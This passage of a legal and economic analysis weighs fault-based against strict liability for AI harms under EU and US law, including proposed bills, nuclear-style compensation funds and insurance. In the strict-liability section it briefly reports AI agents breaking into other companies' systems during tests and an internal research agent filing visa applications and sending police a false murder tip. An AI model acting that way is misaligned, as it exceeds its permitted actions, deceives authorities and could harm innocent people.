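The directive's clearest limit is that it does not cover purely financial losses. If a defective robot breaks a worker's leg and she misses ten months' pay, the manufacturer owes her that pay. The rejected job applicant who lost the same amount can claim nothing from the software's developer under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. The directive would make a company that sells such an agent under its own brand liable without fault for injuries, but not for losses like these. As AI agents start to make payments and sign contracts, financial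 loss may become one of the most common kinds of harm they cause.

The EU deliberately left these harms out of the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive protects natural persons, not companies, and its drafters excluded data used for work because they feared too many lawsuits. It does not affect claims under other laws. Supporters of existing law can fairly add that the AI Liability Directive would not have changed which harms are compensable, because it left that to national law.

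The withdrawn directive would have helped claimants with proof in the cases where the product rules don't. Suppose the same faulty software sends one robot mower into a private greenhouse and another into a greenhouse at a plant nursery. The private owner can rely on disclosure and the presumptions of defect and causation, but the nursery has to prove under national law that someone was careless, even though the evidence is in the same company's files. Frattone therefore expects the withdrawal to hurt victims more than businesses.

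This gap is easier to accept for firms than for individuals. The nursery can insure its greenhouse and negotiate a warranty with the mower's seller. Someone whose loan application is wrongly rejected by a lender's software, or whose face appears in a fake video, usually had no chance to negotiate. How much national law helps them depends heavily on where they live.

The cost argument is also less persuasive for these cases. The Commission expected the withdrawn proof rules to have almost no effect on insurance premiums, and insurers never put a figure on the increase they feared. Businesses have more reason to complain about the costs of the product rules, which are now law whatever happens to AI liability.

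Better evidence will eventually be available. Member states must publish final appeal judgments under the new directive, the Commission must collect them in a public database, and its first evaluation is due in December 2030. These records should show whether injured people can prove their cases against AI companies. They will include little about people with financial losses or discrimination claims, whose cases fall under other laws, and nothing about people who never sue because proving their case would cost more than they lost.

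## The view that fault should stay but be easier to prove

The plant nursery with the wrecked greenhouse has to prove that somebody was careless in order to win against the mower's manufacturer. People who want to revive something like the AI Liability Directive would keep that requirement, but they would let courts order the manufacturer to hand over its records and would spare the nursery part of the proof.

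Politicians on this side differ on how much of the old text to keep. The S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*, a press release of 22 October 2026, called for the directive itself to return. In April 2025 Brando Benifei and Axel Voss had instead written to the Commission to propose including an updated version in its next digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) reports that the two recalled negotiators taking safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the directive would cover them. If so, it is odd to cite the AI Act as a reason for not needing the directive.

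Parliament's decision not to sue over the withdrawal is weak evidence of how much support the idea had. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that progressive members dropped the matter to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

Civil-society groups agree about the problem but want a stronger remedy. CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) argues that new rules should "at the very least" include liability without fault. It describes a consumer who suffers discrimination by an insurer's AI system, and a citizen who loses welfare benefits because of a faulty risk assessment. Both would naturally complain to the deployer, but the revised Product Liability Directive mostly does not cover deployers. Those who defend fault-based liability are mainly legal scholars.

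### Why keep fault

Benifei argues that fines punish companies without compensating victims. This shows that the EU needs some liability rule, but strict liability would also compensate victims, so supporters of a fault-based rule need a different argument.

One argument for keeping fault is that developers collect only part of the benefit their systems create. Suppose an AI system reads hospital scans and finds many tumours that doctors would have missed, but misses a few that they would have found. The patients get most of the benefit and the developer gets a licence fee. If the developer has to pay for every missed tumour, it may withdraw a system that saves lives. Under negligence, it pays only for the misses that reasonable care would have prevented. This argument appears in a law article about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which firms build other products, summarised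 on The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute. The argument is weaker if the developer can charge hospitals enough to cover the damages.

The same article defends negligence because it covers many kinds of conduct. A court can ask whether a developer was careless in guarding its model, using it internally, releasing it openly or supplying a sound model to a dangerous customer. Product liability handles several of these cases poorly, because the model may not be defective or the developer may never have put it on the market.

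Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, adds that most approaches to AI safety focus on the system rather than the people who design, test and maintain it. A negligence case examines those people's decisions. In the nursery's case, a court would ask who tested the mower near glass and who approved its release. However, according to a review of his academic work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Choi prefers strict liability for the near term.

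Courts often end up judging conduct even under strict liability rules, which are supposed to make it irrelevant. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American product liability has drifted back towards negligence in cases about a product's design or warnings. The claimant must show, for instance, that a reasonable alternative design existed. If judges are going to assess reasonable care anyway, fault-based law lets them do so openly and for every kind of harm.

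### Where the standard of care comes from

A common complaint is that nobody knows what careful software development looks like. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how, for this reason, lawyers struggled for years to build negligence claims against software firms.

EU judges can decide what care a firm owed partly from the AI Act's duties and the technical standards based on them. Frattone writes on Verfassungsblog that liability in turn encourages firms to obey the Act. The withdrawn draft would have linked liability to the Act by defining a duty of care as a standard of conduct under national or EU law. An updated text could add the duties of general-purpose model developers, which the 2024 redraft left out.

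Courts can also set standards. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs then carried none. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites the case to show that an industry's custom does not settle what reasonable practice is. Tug owners could learn from the judgment that they needed working radios. A strict liability judgment would have shown them only that they had to pay for lost barges, leaving them to work out how to prevent the losses.

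*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the tugboat ruling to AI, arguing that a developer has a duty to act when its safety logs and risk assessments reveal a danger. The developer has less excuse than the tug owners because it already has the warning in its files, whereas they had failed to get the equipment that would have warned them of the storm.

An industry can learn from judgments only if cases get that far. Frattone warns that unclear rules and hidden information lead to private settlements that obscure who was responsible. The same could have happened under the 2022 draft if a developer had accepted a presumption of breach to avoid disclosing its files. The industry would therefore learn more under a revived law if judges could insist on disclosure.

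### Dividing the bill

Fault also gives courts a way to split the cost when several parties contributed to the harm. Suppose the rejected job applicant proves her €30,000 loss. The court finds the developer 70% responsible because its training data was unrepresentative, and the employer 30% responsible because it never checked the rejections. The developer's share is €21,000 and the employer's is €9,000.

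Colorado has put this idea into law for claims under its anti-discrimination rules where automated decision technology materially influenced an important decision. The 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains.

The person using the system can also bear part of the blame. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that how much depends on whether the person could exercise meaningful judgment. A recruiter who has to clear 150 applications in ten minutes has four seconds for each, so most of the blame should probably go to whoever set that pace.

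Contracts often determine who pays before any court does. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* describes start-ups that adapt someone else's model and have to accept terms making them liable for any harm the adapted model causes. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, wants joint liability along the whole supply chain, a ban on unfair terms and a presumption that the firms share liability equally. The applicant could then collect the full €30,000 from either firm, and each would bear €15,000 unless the evidence supported a different split. Equal shares are easy to apply, but a small employer that wanted to pay less would need the developer's records to prove that it should.

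Strict liability can also divide costs. Parliament's 2020 draft would have split them among operators according to how much control each had. Fault has the narrower advantage that a careful firm can expect to pay less than its careless partner.

### What people can already learn about a decision

Claimants have gained some access to information without the directive. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. Two EU Court of Justice rulings have strengthened this right.

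Because of the SCHUFA ruling of 2023, a scoring agency has to explain a credit score that a bank relies on heavily. Without the ruling, the agency could say that it had made no decision, and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that sending a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

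The Court also suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The rejected job applicant needs this explanation because she wants to know whether her CV would have passed without the gap.

National courts had previously reached different conclusions. Frattone contrasts the 2014 German judgment that protected SCHUFA's formula with a 2020 decision by the District Court of The Hague, which ruled that a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life, largely because people could not check how it assessed them. The cases are not fully comparable, since one concerned a private company's secrets and the other concerned the state's use of personal data. But after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a German court can no longer refuse an explanation simply by invoking trade secrecy.

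These rulings help only people about whom a system has made a decision, so they don't help the nursery or the father whose baby was in the stroller. Even the applicant would get only an explanation of her own result, not the developer's test reports or training data, and she would still have to prove fault. If a recruiter genuinely made the decision, she might not get the explanation either.

### One greenhouse in three countries

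For everything else, the claimant's chances depend on national law. The nursery would face a different task in Germany, France and Belgium.

German courts eased the proof of fault long before AI. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a farmer whose chickens died after a vet injected them with contaminated vaccine. It ruled that once the claimant proves that a defect in the manufacturer's product caused the damage, the manufacturer has to prove that it was not at fault. To benefit from this rule, the nursery would first have to convince the judge that the software was defective. German judges can order a party to produce documents, but claimants cannot demand files just to find out whether they have a case.

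In France, a judge can order measures to secure evidence before a lawsuit begins if the claimant has a legitimate reason. French product liability law also covers property used for business, which the EU does not require. The nursery might therefore not have to prove fault, as long as France keeps that extension when it puts the revised directive into national law.

Since 2020, Belgian evidence law has allowed a judge, in exceptional cases, to shift the burden of proof to the other side if the normal rule would be manifestly unreasonable. A case involving an opaque AI system might qualify, but the nursery could not know in advance whether its judge would agree.

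If the mower did not count as a high-risk system, the nursery would have no right to disclosure under the 2022 text, so reviving that text unchanged would do little to reduce these differences. Supporters of a revival would do better to copy the disclosure rule in the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers all products.

### Did the withdrawal make the law more complicated?

Nannini thinks fault should stay but be easier to prove. He argues that the withdrawal, which the Commission presented as simplification, leaves companies with 27 sets of rules on evidence, causation and the burden of proof. A large American firm can pay lawyers in every country, while a European start-up has to spend money on legal advice that it could have spent on its product. *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (Lagodinsky, 2025) argues similarly that investors cannot tell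 which national rules or judge a company will face.

Those 27 regimes existed before the withdrawal, so the law is more complicated only in comparison with what it would have been under the directive. The directive would have simplified it modestly, because the draft let each country keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

Nannini's cost figures come from other fields and support his argument less than they seem to. He cites research that the EU's data protection regulation cut company profits by 8.1% on average. But that regulation applies directly in every member state, so its costs are mostly those of complying with one demanding law rather than 27 different ones. His tax figures are more relevant. Tax compliance costs reached 1.9% of turnover by 2019, which his source attributes to countries adding requirements to EU directives. But the withdrawn draft directive would also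 have allowed countries to add requirements.

He also suggests that foreign companies can enter the EU through a country with lenient liability rules. This would seldom help them, because courts normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurs.

Nannini's argument is more convincing about the future. He expects governments to react to accidents with their own rules, which would push national regimes further apart. Italy moved in this direction in September 2025, just before the Commission formally withdrew the directive, when its AI law authorised the government to write special rules on the burden of proof in AI damages cases. EU law may limit this divergence, since national courts must make EU rights effective in practice. Nannini accepts that judges could reach some of the directive's results this way, though unevenly.

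Mindy Duffourc, writing for Maastricht University, is less worried about this. She thinks fault depends so much on local legal traditions that harmonisation may work better from the bottom up, as national courts gain experience with AI cases. That could take a long time, and people injured early on would bear the losses in the meantime.

### Slow courts and tidy files

Critics of negligence doubt that courts can keep up with AI development. A damages case can last for years, and the developer has probably replaced the model by the time of the judgment. The ruling may still be useful if it concerns working methods, such as whether to investigate a warning from testers before release, because these change more slowly than models. But a few judgments spread over 27 countries would teach developers little. For the next several years, the AI Act and its technical standards will probably have more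 influence on what counts as careful.

That strengthens another objection, which is that firms might aim to have the right documents instead of a safe system. An essay in Noema argues that a developer that completes all the standard tests and training before release is unlikely to be liable if someone then bypasses its safeguards to run a huge online scam. This probably holds even if its engineers knew the safeguards would fail.

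Defenders of negligence can answer with the tugboat case, in which following custom did not protect the owners. The German civil code likewise requires the necessary care, even where that exceeds what is usual. The 2022 draft weakened this reply, however, because its presumption against providers of high-risk systems depended on breaches of the AI Act. Firms that follow the official technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act, so a provider could have met every standard, ignored an alarming test result and still escaped the draft's presumption. Hungary's shorter 2024 proposal would have covered any proven fault, which makes it a better starting point for a revival.

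Duffourc and Frattone also object that a law limited to proof would harmonise little, so companies would still need legal advice in each country. Zenner proposes full harmonisation instead, possibly through a regulation, but that is even less likely to persuade the governments that resisted the 2022 draft.

Nannini proposes a narrower law that would harmonise procedure only for claims arising from the serious incidents that firms must report under the AI Act. Governments might find that easier to accept. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring could qualify. But the provider has to notice the problem and report it, and it would rarely notice one rejected application among 200.

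None of these changes would help if nobody was at fault. Duffourc gives the example of opaque medical AI, where it is often unclear who made a mistake, if anyone did. A claimant could argue that using such a system was itself careless, but that is hard to maintain if the system is more accurate than the doctors it assists. *Acting with AI*, which defends fault-based liability for AI agents, concedes that strict liability serves victims better when evidence about how people and the system interacted is unavailable.

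## The view that developers should be strictly liable

A fault-based law does little for a claimant who cannot find out what went wrong, however much it helps with proof. Under strict liability, the father in the stroller case would only have to show that the robot hit the stroller. The firms behind the robot could argue afterwards about who, if anyone, had made a mistake.

Parliament asked for a strict liability rule in 2020. Support grew again in 2026, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, and several new proposals go further than Parliament did by making developers liable.

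### Why care may not be enough

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, has drafted a strict liability law for US states to copy. It argues that nobody can prove negligence when a few companies keep their design, training and safety decisions to themselves (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Disclosure orders solve part of this problem, but the documents may show that the company did everything a careful company would have done.

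Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that advanced AI belongs under an existing exception in American law. Liability for accidents mostly depends on negligence, but people who carry out "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, are liable even if they were careful. A blasting crew that sends a rock through somebody's window has to pay for it, whatever precautions it took. Porcaro notes that AI companies themselves say their models are getting better at exploiting security flaws and that no safeguard against misuse is perfect. If that is true, some danger remains after everyone has taken care. Strict liability would also spare judges from having to work out from the latest research what a reasonable developer would have done.

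Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, cites an Axios report that leading AI executives and researchers believe a major incident is inevitable.

Porcaro concedes that his argument might fail in court, because the doctrine has traditionally covered risks of injury and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. American courts also ask whether an activity is in common use, which is why driving a car does not count as ultrahazardous. Using a chatbot is now about as ordinary as driving, but only a few companies train the most powerful models, so the result could depend on which activity the judge considers. A legislature could settle this by naming the activity in a statute.

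Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, worries most about catastrophes. In a negligence case, the claimant usually has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. But researchers do not yet know how to make very capable systems reliably do what their developers intend, so a company could take every known precaution and still release a system it should have withheld. Courts seldom treat the decision to release a product as careless in itself. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm even if the release was not careless, so it would have to decide whether the release was worth the risk. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

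Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa, wrote a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee in 2025, after the Commission had announced the directive's withdrawal. He recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator, mainly because it would give the EU one clear rule. Claims would no longer depend on 27 national ideas of carelessness, which are the largest source of difference between countries, but some differences would remain. The father would still have to prove that the robot caused his trauma, and unless the new law covered that loss, his own country's law would decide whether he could claim for it.

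The revised Product Liability Directive does not cover products that are not yet on the market. Kim van Sparrentak has called for a liability act that would address this gap by covering testing and development. According to Kahn, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that an internal research agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither incident did much harm, but the authorities learned of them only months later. If the tip had led to the arrest of an innocent person, EU product liability law would not have helped that person.

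### One defendant or several

Supporters of strict liability disagree about who should be liable. Bertolini wants the victim to have a single point of contact because, as he argued in earlier work, the law should pick the party best able to identify a risk, control it and spread its cost, for example through insurance. That party, the operator, would pay the victim and then try to recover money from the firms that contributed to the accident. In the stroller case, the operator could well be the cleaning company, which would then pursue the robot maker. His proposal therefore makes developers strictly liable only if they are also the responsible operator.

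Porcaro would make the company that hosts a model jointly liable with the person who uses it. A developer falls under this rule when it runs its own model for customers, as most leading companies do, or when it tests the model itself. If somebody else downloads a copy and runs it on a rented server, the developer is not liable under this rule.

The model law, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), goes furthest in singling out developers. Only "frontier" developers would be liable, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and control a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Several can be liable for the same harm, for instance if one company built the model and another large developer retrained it, and they can divide the damages according to how much each contributed. Businesses that use the model, firms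 that build products on it, resellers, cloud providers and ordinary users would not be liable under this law, although victims could still sue them for negligence under other rules.

The bill would also void any contract clause that requires a customer to cover the developer's liability. The institute argues that developers use such clauses to push the cost onto small firms that cannot test or repair the model.

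Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to balance its grid, and the agent cuts off power to half the country. A developer trained the model, a consultancy adapted it, and a cloud provider hosts it. Under the institute's bill, the developer pays. Under Porcaro's rule, the victims can sue either the cloud provider or the electricity company. Bertolini would hold liable whichever party the law names as operator, so the victims would know in advance whom to sue. That is probably the most useful feature of his design in Europe, where claims against several possible injurers can fail because nobody can show which one was responsible.

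### Which systems and which harms

Hacker would reserve what he calls truly strict liability for high-risk systems that are not supposed to hurt anyone, such as driverless cars and medical AI. Other high-risk systems harm people even when they work correctly. A credit-scoring system, for example, has to turn some people down, and it would make little sense for its developer to compensate them all. For these systems he proposes only rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation.

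Hiring software also ranks and rejects people, so a rejected applicant would probably get the presumptions rather than strict liability. Hacker would give small companies and less risky systems the same milder treatment, and consumers would normally be liable only if they were at fault. A general-purpose model would face the high-risk rules only when somebody deployed it for a specific high-risk use. This sensibly avoids applying those rules to developers for every trivial application, but it would also exclude an agent that does damage in a setting nobody had classified as high-risk.

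Hacker links strict liability to compensation for purely financial loss, which the revised Product Liability Directive excludes. He also wants safe harbours, which protect firms that meet certain conditions, and he wants those conditions expressed as numbers where possible. Safe harbours help companies plan, but each one brings the rule closer to fault-based liability, because a firm can avoid paying by meeting a standard of conduct.

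The Future of Life Institute's bill covers only very large harms. It would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, substantially injured or sickened 500 people, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of damage to property. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage can be met by one event or by the total over twelve months. Deaths linked to several models from the same company also count together, so 100 deaths in separate incidents within a year could trigger the law.

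The threshold makes the bill easier to defend as a rule for extraordinary dangers, but it has odd results. If an AI system that controls a chemical plant causes a leak that kills 99 people, injures 400 and leaves critical infrastructure intact, their families get nothing under the bill. If one more person died, the developer would owe compensation to all of them. The families of the 99 could still sue for negligence or under product liability law, but they would face the problems of proof that the bill is meant to solve.

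Unlike Parliament's 2020 draft, the institute's bill does not cap compensation. It also does not require insurance. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or against its design. Parliament's draft partly allowed defences for natural disasters, war and the victim's own carelessness. The bill does not expressly include any of these, so a court would have to decide whether the usual defences still apply.

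The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also published a milder alternative, which treats AI models as products because American courts are unsure whether they are. Under it, claimants would have to rely on defect-based liability, much as they will in the EU from 9 December 2026.

### American proposals in 2026

Many American politicians now say that AI companies should be liable, but fewer mean strict liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. It also reports that, according to legal experts, few precedents establish who pays for an agent's actions or how careful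 a developer has to be. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

The clearest strict liability proposal in Congress is the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct), which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in October. It would make developers pay for harm done by their AI agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue.

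At a Senate hearing on agents that attack other computers, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, used the language of product liability at the same hearing, saying "At the end of the day, they're a product," as quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he made liability depend on whether a company had built the product recklessly. His bill with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would not impose strict liability either, though accounts of its standard differ. Roll Call describes it as covering reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users, while Stanciuc describes a failure to set reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. The difference matters because recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

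An earlier bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, combines strict liability with a fault standard. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists a strict liability claim among several, but the design claim requires proof that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. Strict liability in American product law also normally requires a defect. Under the bill, a deployer can ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent.

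Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill also combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. In September, Senate negotiators worked on a bill built around a duty of care. That bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

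Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc calls it similar to what van Sparrentak wants. Altman's outline does not specify whether a careful company would still have to pay, so it does not count as a strict liability proposal.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Strict? |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (Trahan), discussion draft | Developers, for harm done by their agents | Yes |
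| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, model law for states | Frontier developers, for catastrophic harm only | Yes |
| Hawley–Murphy bill on AI agents | Developers and users, for hacking incidents | No, depends on reckless or unreasonable conduct |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse a system | Partly; the design claim requires a lack of reasonable care |
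| Blackburn's draft | Developers, with some liability for deployers | Partly; it includes negligence claims too |
| Senate negotiators' draft | AI firms | No, a duty of care |
| Altman's framework | Companies with models that can attack on their own | Not specified |

### Charging for near misses

A company that destroyed a city could not pay for the losses, so the threat of damages for a catastrophe deters less than it should. Weil proposes making companies pay in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have ended much worse. Punitive damages go beyond the claimant's loss, and American courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop for dangerous AI.

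Suppose a weakness in a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing €1 trillion, for which nobody could collect damages. The expected cost of the disaster is €10 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident for which somebody can sue. If the court adds €100 million to the damages for the minor accident, the developer's expected payment rises by €10 million, which equals the expected cost of the disaster. The developer then has a financial reason to fix the weakness, although it would never pay for the disaster itself.

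Someone has to estimate the probability, and no court has the data to choose between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. If the lower figure is right, the correct sum is €1 million. The method also requires a victim who has suffered a loss, because a court can only add to an existing damages claim. Anthropic's false tip to the police was the kind of warning that Weil wants companies to take seriously, but the police treated it as spam and no loss resulted.

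This idea would be difficult to apply in Europe. Most EU countries do not award punitive damages, and in 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce an American punitive damages award. The closest European equivalent would be a regulator's fine after a reported incident. The AI Act's fines could serve that purpose if they reflected the harm that might have happened as well as the harm that did, but such fines would not be liability law.

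### How the nuclear industry pays

Nuclear power is the most developed example of strict liability for accidents that a single insurer would not cover. Most western European countries with reactors belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, which makes a plant's operator pay for nuclear damage regardless of fault. Victims cannot sue anyone else, including the firm that built the reactor. The operator must hold insurance or an equivalent guarantee. In return, a country may limit the operator's liability, though since 2022 that limit has generally had to be at least €700 million. The operator is exempt if the damage results from war or insurrection, but remains liable for most other causes.

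The United States added a shared fund. Under the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute too, up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers total around $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about costs beyond that.

This arrangement gives every owner a reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners set up an institute that inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. They had other reasons to do this, including the fear that regulators or the public would shut the industry down, but sharing the bill for an accident also gives owners a reason to monitor each other's safety.

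AI developers could probably afford a fund of the same size. Five leading companies could match the $16 billion by promising to pay $3.2 billion each after an accident, and they already spend tens of billions on data centres. They would also have good reason to inspect one another's safety tests, although they would have to share information they now keep secret from competitors.

Fukushima shows one limit of the comparison. Japanese law set no cap on the operator's liability but required it to have only ¥120 billion in financial security. Compensation after the 2011 disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. Unlimited liability alone would have given the victims little, so the Japanese state had to provide the money and recover it over decades from the operator and other power companies.

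The nuclear precedent is also limited because the rules make the company that runs the reactor liable and protect the company that designed it. Applied literally to the cleaning robots, they would make the cleaning company liable and exempt the robot maker. Advocates of developer liability can use the precedent more easily for models that developers host themselves, because the same company designs and runs the system.

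Finally, a reactor stays in one place, and a government can refuse a licence to an operator without insurance. Anyone can copy a published model to another country in minutes. A fund for AI would therefore have to rely on contributions from developers that want to do business in the countries that require them.

### What insurers cover today

Some insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies, while others sell cover specifically for it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The insurer WR Berkley drafted a much broader clause that would exclude almost any claim connected with AI from several kinds of cover. Munich Re, by contrast, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and since 2025 the start-up Armilla has sold cover,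 backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when AI tools make mistakes.

These policies suit a shop whose chatbot promises a customer a discount that doesn't exist, but they are far too small for a failure of the electricity grid. Insurers also fear that many customers will suffer the same loss at once. Unlike a warehouse fire, a fault in a popular model can affect every company that uses it on the same day.

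If lawmakers make insurance compulsory before anyone sells it, they in effect ban the activity. Weil nevertheless favours compulsory cover that rises with a model's dangerous abilities, because an insurer with its own money at stake would insist on tests before agreeing to a price. That would work well for moderate losses. For rare disasters, insurers would have to set prices without claims data, so prices would depend as much on how cautious the insurers were as on how risky the model was.

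### Objections and replies

Kahn mentions the danger that strict liability would stop open-source developers from publishing. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot see who uses them, cannot take them back and earns nothing from most copies. If it had to pay for any harm strangers caused with them, it would probably keep the weights private, and universities and small firms would lose models they can study and adapt.

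The Future of Life Institute's bill limits developers' liability in several ways. It exempts accredited universities, and its computing threshold exempts hobbyists and nearly all small companies. Developers above the threshold would pay for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of publication. But this clause refers to "high-capability" models without defining the term, which could leave developers unsure whether they would be liable if they published. The threshold may also miss some dangerous models. Altman has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models. He competes with their developers, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but if small models do become dangerous, the exemption would leave their victims with no new legal remedy.

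**Developers would take over their customers' businesses.** Kahn raises this objection too. If a developer must pay when a hospital misuses its model, it has a reason to stop selling access to hospitals and offer its own diagnostic service, where it controls every step. Start-ups that now build products on other companies' models would lose their supplier and have to compete with it.

Supporters can reply that a developer could charge risky customers more or set conditions on use, as insurers do, and that a law limited to catastrophes would not cover most hospitals' ordinary mistakes. The objection is still serious for the institute's bill. Recovering money from customers would be a developer's simplest alternative to doing their work itself, and the bill bans it. Bertolini's design handles the objection better because whoever pays the victim can pursue the firm that made the mistake, so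 a developer would not have to take over a hospital's work to avoid paying for its carelessness.

**Users would stop taking care.** An electricity company that knows the developer will pay might dismiss the engineers who could take over by hand. Where the careless user is also the victim, courts can reduce the damages, as they commonly do after road accidents. Where others are harmed, users remain liable for their own negligence, and the institute's bill expressly preserves such claims. But few victims would bring them, because they could collect from the developer without proving fault. The developer could seek contributions only from other developers, so unless regulators stepped in, the electricity company might never pay for dismissing its engineers. Letting developers recover from careless deployers would solve most of this problem. It would also bring back the lawsuits about fault that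 strict liability was supposed to avoid, though these would be between companies with lawyers and records.

Strict liability cannot make a company pay money it does not have, and some losses are larger than insurers will cover. Critics conclude that the rule would drive developers out of business or out of the country without helping the victims of a disaster.

Without strict liability, the loss still falls on the people who were hurt, or on taxpayers if the government helps them, while the developer keeps the profits from taking the risk. A legislature could require cover up to the amount that insurers and a common fund can provide, and leave the developer liable with its own assets for the rest. That would compensate the victims of a large accident, such as a regional blackout. If a disaster were too large for any fund to cover, the state would have to pay, as it did in Japan, and the time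 to make the developer pay would have been earlier, after the near misses.

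## How each rule affects what a developer spends on safety

The prospect of paying damages after an accident can lead a developer to spend money on preventing one. Economists compare liability rules mainly by how much prevention they lead to, and most start from the work of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules by the benefits people get from an activity, minus the harm from accidents and the cost of preventing them. He left out legal costs, fairness and people's dislike of risk. He also assumed that courts recognise carelessness and that whoever owes damages can pay them. Neither assumption is safe for AI, and the result changes in a different way depending on which one fails.

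### The simplest case

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that controls pumps in industrial plants. If the agent fails badly, it will flood neighbouring businesses and cause €100 million of damage. The neighbours have no contract with the developer, and the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover business property, so they depend on national tort law. With no safety spending, the chance of a flood is 10%. Spending €2 million on testing cuts it to 4%, and spending €5 million cuts it to 2%.

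| Safety spending | Chance of a flood | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | €10 million | €10 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| €2 million | 4% | €4 million | €6 million | €6 million | €2 million |
| €5 million | 2% | €2 million | €7 million | €7 million | €5 million |

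Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability. Spending €2 million is best for society because it reduces expected harm by €6 million, while spending another €3 million would reduce it by only €2 million more.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for every flood, so its costs are the same as society's and it chooses to spend €2 million. Under negligence, a court that knows these figures requires €2 million of testing and no more. The developer owes nothing if it does this testing but pays for any flood if it doesn't, so it also spends €2 million. The rules differ only in who bears the remaining €4 million of expected harm, which is the developer under strict liability and the neighbours under negligence.

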